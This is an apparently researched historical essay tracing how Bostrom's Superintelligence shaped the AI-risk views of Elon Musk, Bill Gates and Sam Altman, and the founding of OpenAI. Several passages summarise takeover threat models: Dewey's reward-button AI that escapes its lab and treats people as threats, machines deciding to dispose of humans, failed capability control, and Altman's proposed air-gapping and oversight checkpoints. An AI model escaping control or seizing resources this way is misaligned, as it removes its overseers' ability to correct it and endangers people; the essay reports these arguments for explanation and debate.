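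Press coverage of Musk's posts varied in quality. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* described *Superintelligence* as a book "that involves a robot uprising". Pasick, in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, used the posts to introduce a long explanation of the specialists' arguments. He quoted Bostrom on a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi, and then Yudkowsky and two of Bostrom's colleagues at FHI, Daniel Dewey and Stuart Armstrong. Dewey described an AI that is rewarded when a button is pressed. It escapes from its laboratory, converts much of the Earth into machines that guard and press the button, and then lists threats to future presses, with people near the top. Readers who reached Pasick's article through Musk's posts got a fair account of instrumental convergence without needing the book.

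Business Insider quoted an opposing view from Bruno Olshausen, a Berkeley professor and an adviser to Vicarious, an AI company in which Musk had invested. Olshausen thought researchers understood too little about the brain to build anything that could get out of control, "absent a major paradigm shift".

### What Musk had said before the book came out

Several of the same reports noted that Musk had raised the subject before. The evidence is uneven because most of the earliest events are known only from accounts given years later.

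| When | What happened | When the account dates from |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warns Musk about AI | 2023 |
| 2012 or soon after | Musk invests in DeepMind | June 2014 for the stake, 2023 for the sum and timing |
| 2013 | Musk and Larry Page of Google quarrel about AI | 2023, and again in court in 2026 |
| Late 2013 | Musk tries to stop Google from buying DeepMind | 2023 |
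| 12 April 2014 | Musk jokes about dangerous AI in a video | The time |
| 17 June 2014 | Musk calls AI potentially dangerous on television | The time |
| 3 July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain | The time |
| 2 August 2014 | Musk recommends the book | The time |

The April video is the earliest that Emerj's founder could find. In it, Musk and the investor Steve Jurvetson joke about *The Terminator*, a film in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. SpaceX had named a server cluster Cyberdyne Systems, after the company that builds the network in the films. This shows only that Musk was familiar with the idea.

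In June he was more serious when the business channel CNBC asked him about Vicarious, a company that hoped to reach human-level intelligence in vision, language and motor control. Musk said that he had invested in it, and earlier in DeepMind, to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" rather than to make a return, because he thought there was "potentially a dangerous outcome there". When the presenters reacted with surprise, he reminded them of *The Terminator* and said that the people in that story had not expected such an ending either. They asked what he could do about the danger, and he said he didn't know. One of them suggested escaping to Mars, and he replied that the AI would chase people there. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, reported the interview the next day.

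Musk volunteered on CNBC that fear was behind his investment in an AI company, sixteen days before the book came out and long before he had a lawsuit that this explanation could help him win. The investment alone is weak evidence of fear, since plenty of people invested in AI to make money, and a shareholder who only watches does nothing to make the technology safer. Advance copies of the book must have existed by then, because Rees had supplied his blurb, so it is just possible that Musk had seen one, but nothing he said in the interview suggests it. He mentioned a film, a comedy sketch and a feeling that something might go wrong.

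### What Musk and others remembered later

Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, traces Musk's worry about AI to a conversation with Hassabis. They met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory, where Musk explained that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, since machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

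Gizmodo, summarising a New York Times history of OpenAI, gives a slightly different version. In it, Musk talked about escaping overpopulation and other dangers, and Hassabis answered that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars. In a 2026 conversation with Yascha Mounk, Hassabis's biographer also dates Musk's declared terror of AI to this first meeting.

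These memories were recounted a decade later, and a detail like the minute's silence in the canteen may have been embellished. But Isaacson quotes Hassabis as well as Musk, and in 2014 Musk made the same point about Mars to CNBC that Hassabis had reportedly made to him. This is some evidence for the story, or at least for the idea that Musk had accepted Hassabis's point by then.

If the story is right, some of the arguments in *Superintelligence* reached Musk two years before the book did, from a man who was trying to build the technology. The arguments may have come from the same people Bostrom drew on. DeepMind's founders had contact with that circle through Yudkowsky, who had helped to connect the company with Peter Thiel.

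The evidence for the quarrel with Page is weaker. According to Isaacson, Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto and brought up the dangers of AI almost obsessively, while Page dismissed them. At Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in 2013, Musk argued that AI could make humans irrelevant or extinct unless people built in safeguards. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of favouring his own species. Musk answered that he was "pro-human".

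When Musk heard at the end of that year that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop it. They talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour from a closet at a party in Los Angeles. Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". The attempt failed. Page agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member, but the council met only once.

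The account of the quarrel comes from Musk's side, and the two men evidently stayed on good terms for a while afterwards. Fortune (2023) notes that in 2014 Page told the interviewer Charlie Rose he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, and puts the real break later, when Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI. Even if the argument was milder than Musk remembers, it would still mean he was worried a year before the book came out.

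Musk has also dated his interest in AI much earlier. In an October 2015 interview at Stanford, listed by Emerj, he recalled deciding as a student that AI would be one of five things to shape humanity's future, along with the internet, sustainable energy, life on other planets and genetics. He called AI and genetics double-edged swords. He was again speaking in retrospect, and he described interest in AI more than fear of it.

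### The other book

By 4 August Musk had recommended a second book on AI risk, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported that day. The book was *Our Final Invention* (2013), written for a general audience by the documentary maker James Barrat. Musk called it "also worth reading", as quoted in Shortform's *Our Final Invention*. Barrat's title echoes Good's remark about the last invention, and he makes Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources.

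Nobody knows which of the two books Musk read first, but Barrat's had come out the year before Bostrom's. So even if reading did change Musk's mind in 2014, Bostrom's book was not necessarily the one that changed it. Musk could have found almost any idea from the early chapters of *Superintelligence* in Barrat's book, in easier prose.

### October 2014

Musk next spoke about AI at length on 6 October, at a *Vanity Fair* conference, where he used new vocabulary. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, quotes him on a machine engaged in "recursive self-improvement" whose "utility function" is "detrimental to humanity". "Recursive self-improvement" is the specialists' name for the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. A utility function describes how much an agent values each possible outcome, and therefore what it is trying to bring about.

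In June, Musk had cited a film, but by October he could outline an argument that a machine might become very powerful very quickly and might be pursuing the wrong goal. The argument did not depend on malice or a robot army. The timing suggests that he had learned something in between, and he had recommended two books on the subject during those months. But his wording does not show that he learned it from the book, because specialists had used both terms for years and he could also talk to people such as Hassabis.

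His best-known remark came on 24 October, at a symposium for the centenary of aerospace teaching at MIT. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI, and whether it was anywhere near ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* prints the exchange. Musk did not answer the question about his own plans, though he helped to found OpenAI the following year. He said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. He was increasingly inclined to favour regulation, possibly by international bodies as well as governments, to keep people from doing "something very foolish". Then he compared AI research to summoning a demon. In those stories, he said, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure that he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out". When the questioner asked whether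 that ruled out sending HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to Mars, Musk said that HAL would be like a puppy dog by comparison.

Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, a report for *Time*, thought Musk had spoken with unusual force. But while headlines focused on the demon comparison, Musk offered his ranking of the threat as a guess and spent most of his answer urging care and some regulation.

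Musk did not mention Bostrom in this answer. His phrase "existential threat" is close to Bostrom's "existential risk", and the man with the holy water is trying what Bostrom calls capability control, which fails as Bostrom expects. But the demon does not come from the book's argument, in which AI can be dangerous without ill will. Emerj suggests that the demon may have come from *Daemon*, a novel by Daniel Suarez that came up directly beneath Musk's post of 2 August. That is a guess, and stories about summoning demons are common.

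Journalists made the connection to Bostrom themselves. Three days after the symposium, The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* remarked that Musk had "apparently done some heavy reading of late" and referred to his August posts. Among his public statements on AI from April to October, he is known to have named the book only in those posts.

### What Musk told the court

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, where he testified as the first witness on 28 April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he described a longstanding concern about what happens when computers become much smarter than humans. He compared such a machine to a very clever child. Parents can't control the child once it grows up, but they can instil honesty and integrity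 beforehand. This is much closer to Bostrom's preferred solution, shaping the system's goals, than Musk's earlier image of a man trying to control a demon with holy water.

Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'." Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as the AI survived, then called him a "speciesist". According to Courthouse News, Musk was monotone for most of the session and most animated when describing this exchange, which he said had made him concerned about Google's advantage in AI.

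The testimony therefore explains why Musk wanted a rival to Google, but not why he feared AI. By his own account, he was already asking about extinction before Page insulted him. He also testified that he took his fears to President Obama in 2015, at a meeting Isaacson dates to May. Fortune (2026) reports that he illustrated the good and bad outcomes for the jury with *Star Trek* and *The Terminator*, the film he had brought up on CNBC twelve years earlier. The press reports of his testimony trace the story to Page and do not mention Bostrom.

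This evidence warrants caution because Musk's case depended on persuading the jury that he had acted out of concern for safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the Page story "oft-told", and the story also seems to have become more extreme. In Isaacson's version, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people, while in the courtroom version he is content for all humans to die. The dispute was about how OpenAI began and what it had promised, so Musk's reading in 2014 would have been of little use to either side, which would explain the silence about Bostrom.

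### Did the book persuade him?

Musk was already worried about AI before *Superintelligence* was published in July. He told CNBC in June that AI was potentially dangerous and that he had been buying shares to keep an eye on it, so he did not get the idea from the book. The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015) claims otherwise in its headline, but the article's only support is Musk's post of 2 August, which shows that he recommended the book, not what he had believed before.

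The more modest claim that the book made Musk more worried is harder to dismiss. He went from "I don't know" in June to "more dangerous than nukes" in August. Some of that change may reflect the difference between chatting with presenters and writing a short post to get attention, and some may be due to Barrat's book. If Isaacson's account of the closet in Los Angeles is right, Musk was already alarmed enough in 2013 to try to stop Google from buying DeepMind, so it is unlikely that he was converted the following summer.

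Or perhaps he wanted an authority. An Oxford philosopher is more respectable company than *The Terminator*, and Musk may well have been glad of one. But a person who needs an authority usually goes on citing it, and in October, when he had his largest audience, he spoke for himself. He also argued the point where there was no publicity to gain. At a private dinner at Zuckerberg's house on 19 November 2014, Facebook's AI researchers tried to talk him out of his fears. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told them, according to Yann LeCun, who ran the company's AI laboratory and later described the evening to Metz. (A few weeks afterwards Musk telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving cars.)

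Musk mostly lent authority to the book rather than gaining it from Bostrom. Bostrom's name meant little to most of Musk's followers in August 2014, but Musk's endorsement mattered a great deal to people who might buy a book by a philosopher. The Future of Humanity Institute put Musk's post on its web page for the book, next to a line from Bill Gates, and shortened it to "Worth reading… We need to be super careful with AI," leaving out his comparison of AI to nukes.

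The dates best fit the view that the book helped Musk articulate a worry he already had. He was anxious by June 2014 at the latest, and probably by 2012 or 2013. By October 2014 he could explain the danger in terms of self-improvement and badly chosen goals, and *Superintelligence* is one of two books he is known to have recommended between June and October. It probably contributed to this change, but how much depends on what he learned from Barrat and Hassabis.

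## What did Bill Gates say in January 2015, and what did he take from the book?

Bill Gates publicly sided with Musk on 28 January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on the discussion website Reddit. The day before, he had been in Berlin helping to raise $7.5 billion for children's vaccines. Most questions in the session were about his charity or his private life. *My Third AMA* (Gates, 2015), whose title is short for "ask me anything", lists questions about sewage, polio, bitcoin and his two dogs.

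A user named beastcoin asked Gates about AI. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes the question: "How much of an existential threat do you think machine superintelligence will be"? Beastcoin also asked whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people by limiting what machines know. Gates ignored the encryption question and answered the other in five sentences, totaling seventy words.

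Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He predicted that machines would first do a lot of jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", but that a few decades later their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others", and said he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

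Beastcoin had asked how large the threat was, but Gates did not say. He gave no probability and did not repeat the word "existential". He also did not explain what a superintelligent machine might do or why. His timing is vaguer than it looks, because he counted the few decades from the automation of jobs, which he did not date.

The only person Gates named was Musk, who had held his own Reddit session earlier that month. Musk had written there, "The timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned", according to TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk Warned That Humanity 'Should Be Concerned' About This* (2015). Gates made much the same point in his answer, but added a stage about jobs. The "others" may have included Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race.

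Elsewhere in the session Gates was optimistic about the same technology. Asked what personal computing would look like in 2045, he predicted more progress in the next thirty years than ever before. He thought that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and robots would be able to pick fruit and move hospital patients. He was also working with Microsoft on a "Personal Agent" that would remember everything for its owner and help decide what deserved attention. Latin Post (2015) adds that he would probably have become an AI researcher if Microsoft had failed. This optimism is consistent with his worry, because the robots and the assistant belong to the first stage of his forecast, which he expected to go well.

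### What he had already said

Gates had given a better answer a week earlier, in an interview that the journalist Steven Levy published on 21 January. Levy asked him whether he thought AI threatened society or even human survival. A forum thread, *Bill Gates: problem of strong AI with conflicting goals*, reproduces the exchange. Gates distinguished two threats. One was that AI might replace workers faster than policy could adapt or new jobs that give people a sense of purpose could emerge. He did not expect this to be dramatic within ten years, but thought it could be within twenty or thirty. The other was the longer-term problem of "strong AI", which would control resources and have goals that conflicted with human ones.

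So Gates did have a mechanism in mind when he answered beastcoin, but he left it out. A machine that controls resources and has different goals from people is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom describe, though Gates mentioned neither of them to Levy. He put himself "more in the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than in "the Google camp", by which he presumably meant people like Larry Page. In his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Joy, a computer scientist, had called for a halt to research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. One reader of the thread found it odd that Gates grouped himself with Joy. Gates had just told Levy that he did not want to stop or slow anything down.

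Gates knew of the worry about superintelligent AI by 2010, four years before *Superintelligence* came out, but did not share it. That year he reviewed a book by the science writer Matt Ridley and complained that it passed over some of the problems the future might hold. *Superintelligent AI mentioned as a possible risk by Bill Gates*, another forum thread, quotes the passage. Gates listed large-scale bioterrorism and pandemics as the only threats he could foresee that might kill more than a billion people, and added that "some would put super-intelligent computers on that list". The thread's author suggested he might have got the idea from Bostrom, Hawking, Martin Rees or Joy.

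Gates still sounded relaxed in May 2013, when a young member of a television audience in Australia asked him whether AI would ever surpass the human mind. According to Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, he replied that matching human judgement was a solvable problem but would take a very long time, "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says", and that people had climate change and other things to deal with first. Kurzweil's usual date for human-level AI is 2029, which was then sixteen years away, so taken literally Gates was talking about the 2090s. He was probably half joking, but the answer suggests he was less worried than in January 2015, when he said he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned.

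Gates changed his mind during the twenty months that followed. The book came out in that period, but other events may also have influenced him. Google bought DeepMind, image recognition improved quickly, and newspapers around the world reported warnings from Musk and Hawking. Gates was also advising Microsoft, where he could ask researchers directly what their systems could do.

### What the headlines made of it

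The BBC's headline, which survives in a repost, was *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* (2015). The Week's was "Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans". In Australia, The New Daily's *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015) said he was worried about "super robots", which he had not mentioned. Six days after the session, BGR's *Bill Gates is the latest brilliant person to warn* (2015) described his warning as "artificial intelligence could kill us all".

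Gates had written about a concern that would arise a few decades after another change, which had hardly begun. In their headlines, editors put the concern in the present tense, and BGR's added the deaths. Most of the articles were better than their headlines, and several printed all or most of his answer, so people who read on would have seen his timescale. But even a careful report could add to what Gates wrote. In the BBC's story, Rawlinson (2015) described Gates as puzzled by people who were untroubled that AI "could grow too strong for people to control". Gates had written nothing about control on Reddit, so this was a guess at what he meant, though a fair one given what he had told Levy.

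Some of the press treated Gates's answer as part of a wider panic about AI. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed him to "the A.I. panic of 2015" and complained that the obsession with superintelligence was getting bigger and dumber. Emerj's compiler thought the reaction was out of proportion, since Gates had mentioned the danger only once, briefly, and many of the articles about it hardly quoted him.

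A journalist linked Bostrom to Gates's remarks. *Forbes* covered the session the same day, in an article that the Malaysian politician Lim Kit Siang copied onto his website as *Bill Gates Also Worries Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* (2015). The writer recommended *Superintelligence* to anyone who wanted to understand the threat "Musk and Gates are talking about" and added that the book seemed to be the main foundation for the recent concern. The article's only evidence for this is that Musk had recommended the book. Anyone who read the article quickly would have thought that Gates had been talking about the book too.

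### Did Microsoft's own researcher disagree with him?

Many of the reports contrasted Gates with Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory and had chaired the Asilomar panel in 2009, though neither man was answering the other. HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* presented their views as an argument: "Microsoft: 'AI Isn't A Threat'. Bill Gates: 'Yes It Is'". The Week wrote that Horvitz had spoken a few days before Gates. He may have recorded his remarks then, since they come from a video marking an AAAI award, but the BBC (2015) dated its story about the video 28 January, the day of the Reddit session.

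Horvitz's full words, in BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, are milder than the summaries. He acknowledged concerns about losing control of "certain kinds of intelligences" in the long term, but said he "fundamentally" didn't "think that's going to happen" because "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". Rawlinson's story the next day reported only that Horvitz "fundamentally" did not see AI as a threat.

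Horvitz was making a different claim, that things would turn out well because people would take precautions. He thought that machines might one day become conscious, and he worried that they would learn too much about people by combining scraps of data. The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI 'will not end human race'* reported that he also foresaw legal, ethical and psychological problems.

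Gates and Horvitz did differ about how much the public should be reassured. Gates could not see why anyone was as calm about AI as Horvitz was. But Horvitz's confidence depended on people acting in time, which they are unlikely to do if they see nothing to worry about. It's hard to say who was right, because Horvitz did not describe the precautions and Gates did not say what they would have to prevent. Horvitz also had an interest in sounding calm. More than a quarter of his laboratory's attention and resources went into AI, and he predicted in the same video that AI would be the next great battlefield among the big technology companies.

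### The Boao interview

Gates's first recorded public recommendation of *Superintelligence* was on 29 March 2015. Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, was interviewing him and Musk at the Boao Forum, an annual conference of politicians and executives on the Chinese island of Hainan.

Musk spoke first, comparing AI to nuclear research, in which releasing energy is easy but containing it safely is very difficult. He wanted people to put "vastly more effort" into making AI safe than into advancing it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) reports that Gates said his view of the risk was no different from Musk's and that he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book.

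Gates then gave an argument, which he had not done on Reddit. 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) transcribes most of it from a video. He said evolution had given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, a way of turning experience into knowledge, but that it runs on a very slow computer, and he pointed at his head. That computer has little memory, can send data to others only through "this funny mouth thing", and starts from nothing in each new person, who can't even walk. Nobody had yet written such an algorithm in software. Once somebody did, the machine would have none of these limits and would be superhuman "almost as soon as that algorithm is implanted in silicon". Its makers might not notice it passing the human level. It could also read everything on the internet, so people had "essentially been building the content base for the superintelligence".

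Bostrom makes the same point about a machine that reads a library at electronic speed, and the similarity is good evidence that Gates had taken in at least the early chapters by then. But Gates's argument has a gap, because it assumes that a single algorithm explains human learning and that the first working version would be good. A slow or clumsy first version might need years of work before it learned as well as a child, however fast the chips were.

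Gates's statements in January and March are consistent because they describe different intervals. In January he was talking about the decades between programs that take over particular jobs and a machine with general intelligence. In March he was talking about what would follow that machine's arrival, which he expected to take almost no time. Someone who holds both views can be relaxed about when the machine will arrive and still expect little warning.

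Gates also asked of people who dismissed the problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, quotes the line with pleasure. Max Tegmark, a physicist, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had just given $10 million for research on AI safety. Gates had called the research programme "absolutely fantastic".

Other accounts of the interview are less reliable. *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015), a *China Daily* report from the same evening, confirms that Gates mentioned the book. But it then credits Musk with a garbled passage about mathematical models, human evolution and silicon, which looks like Gates's own argument distorted in translation. The Future of Humanity Institute publicised the recommendation but overstated it by saying that Gates had discussed its research, when he had discussed a book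 by its director. It also got the interviewer's name wrong, calling him Robert Li.

### Later recommendations

For the next year or so, Gates continued to treat AI risk as a concern but not a top priority. At the World Economic Forum in January 2016, according to Emerj, he said that an AI that did not share human goals deserved attention but was not a pressing danger. In March, a Reddit user asked him about Musk, Hawking and regulation. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reports that he still agreed with Musk and Hawking but had not seen a concrete proposal for regulating AI.

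On 1 June 2016, at the Code Conference in California, Gates recommended two books on AI, *Superintelligence* and Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* (2015). The second is an introduction to machine learning. Domingos thinks that a single algorithm might derive all knowledge from data, and that inventing it would be one of the great advances in the history of science. Gates had described the human brain in those same terms at Boao. He called AI "the holy grail" of computer science. Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read* reports that his wife Melinda said she could tell what was on his mind from his bag of books, and that there had been "a lot of AI books" in it. It also notes that Gates had not signed the 2015 open letter on AI safety, which Musk, Bostrom and Hawking signed. According to Slashdot's *Bill Gates: AI Is The 'Holy Grail'*, he named two challenges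 at the conference, the same two he had given Levy, which were the loss of jobs and keeping people in control of superintelligent machines.

In his essay "The Age of AI Has Begun", published in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Gates named *Superintelligence* as one of three books that had shaped his thinking about AI. The others were Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *A Thousand Brains* by the neuroscientist and engineer Jeff Hawkins. He said that he did not agree with everything in the books and that the three authors did not agree with each other. He thought an AI might stop caring about people, but did not think the latest systems had made this problem more urgent. That July, according to Henshall (2023) in *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI*, he wrote that the future of AI was neither as grim as some people thought nor as rosy as others did.

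By January 2025 Gates was giving his warmest praise to a different book, *The Coming Wave* (2023), by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. He called it "one of the most important books on AI ever written", according to TweakTown's *Bill Gates weighs in on the AI Revolution*. Suleyman, who by then worked for Microsoft, writes mostly about how hard it will be to keep AI and new biological tools from people who would misuse them.

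### His position in 2026

Gates has since become much more worried, mainly about people. In his annual letter in January 2026, he wrote that AI would change society more than anything else humans had created, and Fortune (2026) highlighted his fear that someone would use it for bioterrorism. On 26 August he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words, titled "The Turbulent AI Era Is Here. The Choices We Make Now Are Critical" (Criminal Law Library Blog, *Bill Gates on the Turbulent AI Era*). He wrote that AI would be "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". He expected it to take both office and manual jobs, and thought that society should reserve some work for humans even where machines could do it better and more cheaply. He also wrote that nobody had a credible plan for the transition (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

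Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that Gates warned about jobs, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and then about systems that people might struggle to control. In a *New York Times* interview reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he rejected the idea that companies making "the most dangerous tool ever invented" should regulate themselves. He promised to bring up AI in every conversation with a world leader, as he had previously done only for global health. He remains hopeful about what AI could do for medicine, farming and schools.

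In 2010, Bill Gates could foresee only bioterrorism and pandemics killing a billion people. He still fears bioterrorism, and now thinks AI will make it easier. He has added loss of control over AI, the danger that *Superintelligence* is about, to his earlier fears.

### How much of the reply came from the book

Someone who had never read *Superintelligence* could have written Gates's seventy words on Reddit. Beastcoin had already used the word "superintelligence", and Musk had already given similar warnings. A week earlier, Gates had told Levy that the effect on jobs would come first and strong AI later. That idea is not particular to Bostrom's book, which is mostly about what happens once a machine reaches the human level.

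His remark to Levy about resources and conflicting goals is a more likely sign of the book's influence, though he could also have picked up the idea from someone who had heard the argument from Omohundro or Yudkowsky. Nobody has recorded when Gates read *Superintelligence*. He knew it well enough to recommend it on 29 March 2015, but he could have finished it the previous autumn or on the flight to China.

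Gates said in 2023 that the book had shaped his thinking. It most likely did so during the twenty months in which he went from joking about Kurzweil to siding with Musk, so it is reasonable to suspect that it influenced his January 2015 reply. The reply itself shows Musk's influence. Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter the summer before, so some of Bostrom's argument may have reached Gates second-hand before he read the book.

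## Why did Sam Altman and Musk, who praised the book, start an AI company?

In early 2015 Sam Altman published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen, but doubted that they would kill everyone. He called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic". That December he and Musk became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new laboratory that aimed to build advanced AI.

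Altman found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether superhuman AI was ten years away or a hundred, and warned that progress could look slow and then "go vertical". As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their objectives in ways nobody predicted. He explained, much as Bostrom does, how a machine could wipe people out even if harming them was not its goal.

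### What Altman asked governments to do

In the second part of the essay, Altman called on the United States and every other government to regulate the development of superhuman AI, and made five proposals. He generally thought governments over-regulated technology, but made an exception where human survival was at stake.

1. A new agency should watch for groups that seem to be training a powerful AI or getting help from one. Companies should periodically show regulators what their systems can do, without having to reveal how.
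2. Developers should take precautions against accidents. Beyond a certain checkpoint, they might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, approve each round of self-improvement by hand, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
3. The first superhuman AI should have rules built into it. It must not harm humanity directly or indirectly. It should detect other such systems under development but do nothing about them, and should otherwise have no effect on the world.
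4. Governments should fund research by groups that comply, especially research on safety.
5. People should work out how to live alongside such machines in the long term, perhaps by merging with them.

Altman admitted that the list was not specific enough and was not very optimistic that the precautions would stop anything except accidental errors. Nobody knew how to build in the rules he wanted. The ban on harming humanity came from Asimov, whose laws Yudkowsky had dismissed as a safety method more than a decade earlier. And if the first superhuman AI is allowed only to detect a careless rival's system, not stop it, people are no safer from that system than before. Inspections and checkpoints were more practical because governments could start on them without new science.

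Altman also hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", so he already thought it mattered who built advanced AI first. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who now heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

### What Bostrom advised

Near the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises people to try to speed up work that reduces existential risk and slow down work that increases it, because he thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters more than how quickly they arrive. For AI, this means research on the control problem should run ahead of research that makes systems more capable.

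He also warns against races, because when several projects are close to success and the winner stands to gain a great deal, each has a reason to cut back on safety. If making a system safe takes six months after everything else works, a project with a year's lead can do the work and still finish six months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would finish four months behind a rival that skipped it. *Superintelligence 28* (2015), from Grace's online reading group, qualifies this argument. The winner has to live with the result, so even a selfish team would spend something on safety, though probably less than everyone else would want.

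Bostrom's remedy is collaboration, which he expects to allow more care, slow progress down, reduce the damage from conflict, spread ideas about safety and share the gains more fairly. He thinks rivals should agree early, while none of them knows who will win, although it is hard to interest people in an agreement about something that still looks remote. For now, he suggests a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals.

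Brundage, commenting for the reading group, objected that many of these proposals assume AI will be easy to improve once it nears human level. A secretive international project makes less sense if progress is slow and difficult. He also doubted that safety always makes a company lose its lead, since customers might prefer careful firms and some products might work better if they are safe. Another member of the group thought everyone would support the common good principle until somebody gained an advantage.

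Bostrom sees dangers both in a singleton, meaning a single dominant power, and in a world of competing powers. A singleton could be one powerful AI or a world government that answers to everybody. One with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe that nobody could reverse, but a singleton could also settle problems that competing powers can't. In a multipolar world, one of many independent groups might release a weapon that is cheap to make and almost impossible to defend against. Owners of digital workers would also have an incentive to keep copying them until the last copy earned only enough to cover its electricity and hardware, however miserable the workers were. Any country that passed a law to protect them would lose the business to one that had not.

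### From a letter on regulation to a laboratory

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit but pay its staff like a start-up. Musk replied within two hours that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

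A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be a "first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people and proposed five governors: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

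In the same email, Altman discussed a letter on regulation that he and Musk had evidently been planning. He suggested releasing it once the laboratory was running, because more people might then support it. He had promised in May to comply with all regulation and to support it "aggressively", so he had not given up on the idea. But in his essay he had treated regulation as the main answer to the danger, and within a few months he was putting the laboratory first.

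By November, the plan was for a board of Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, which would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected to a draft announcement of $100 million in funding. He wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others didn't. OpenAI launched on 11 December. Steven Levy, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open AI*, reported that the backers had pledged more than a billion dollars over a long period. They gave far less. According to an OpenAI blog post cited by Fortune (2024), Musk contributed less than $45 million to the non-profit, and everyone else together contributed just over $90 million.

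In these messages, Altman and Musk worried about DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. On launch day Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Neither man mentioned Bostrom in these exchanges, but they wanted to prevent a singleton, or at least one that belonged to Google.

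### "Probably many is good"

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to Levy at the launch, and the blogger Scott Alexander quoted them that month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk said there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and one a small number, and "we think probably many is good". He wanted each AI to be an extension of somebody's will. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said it would be open source and "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google".

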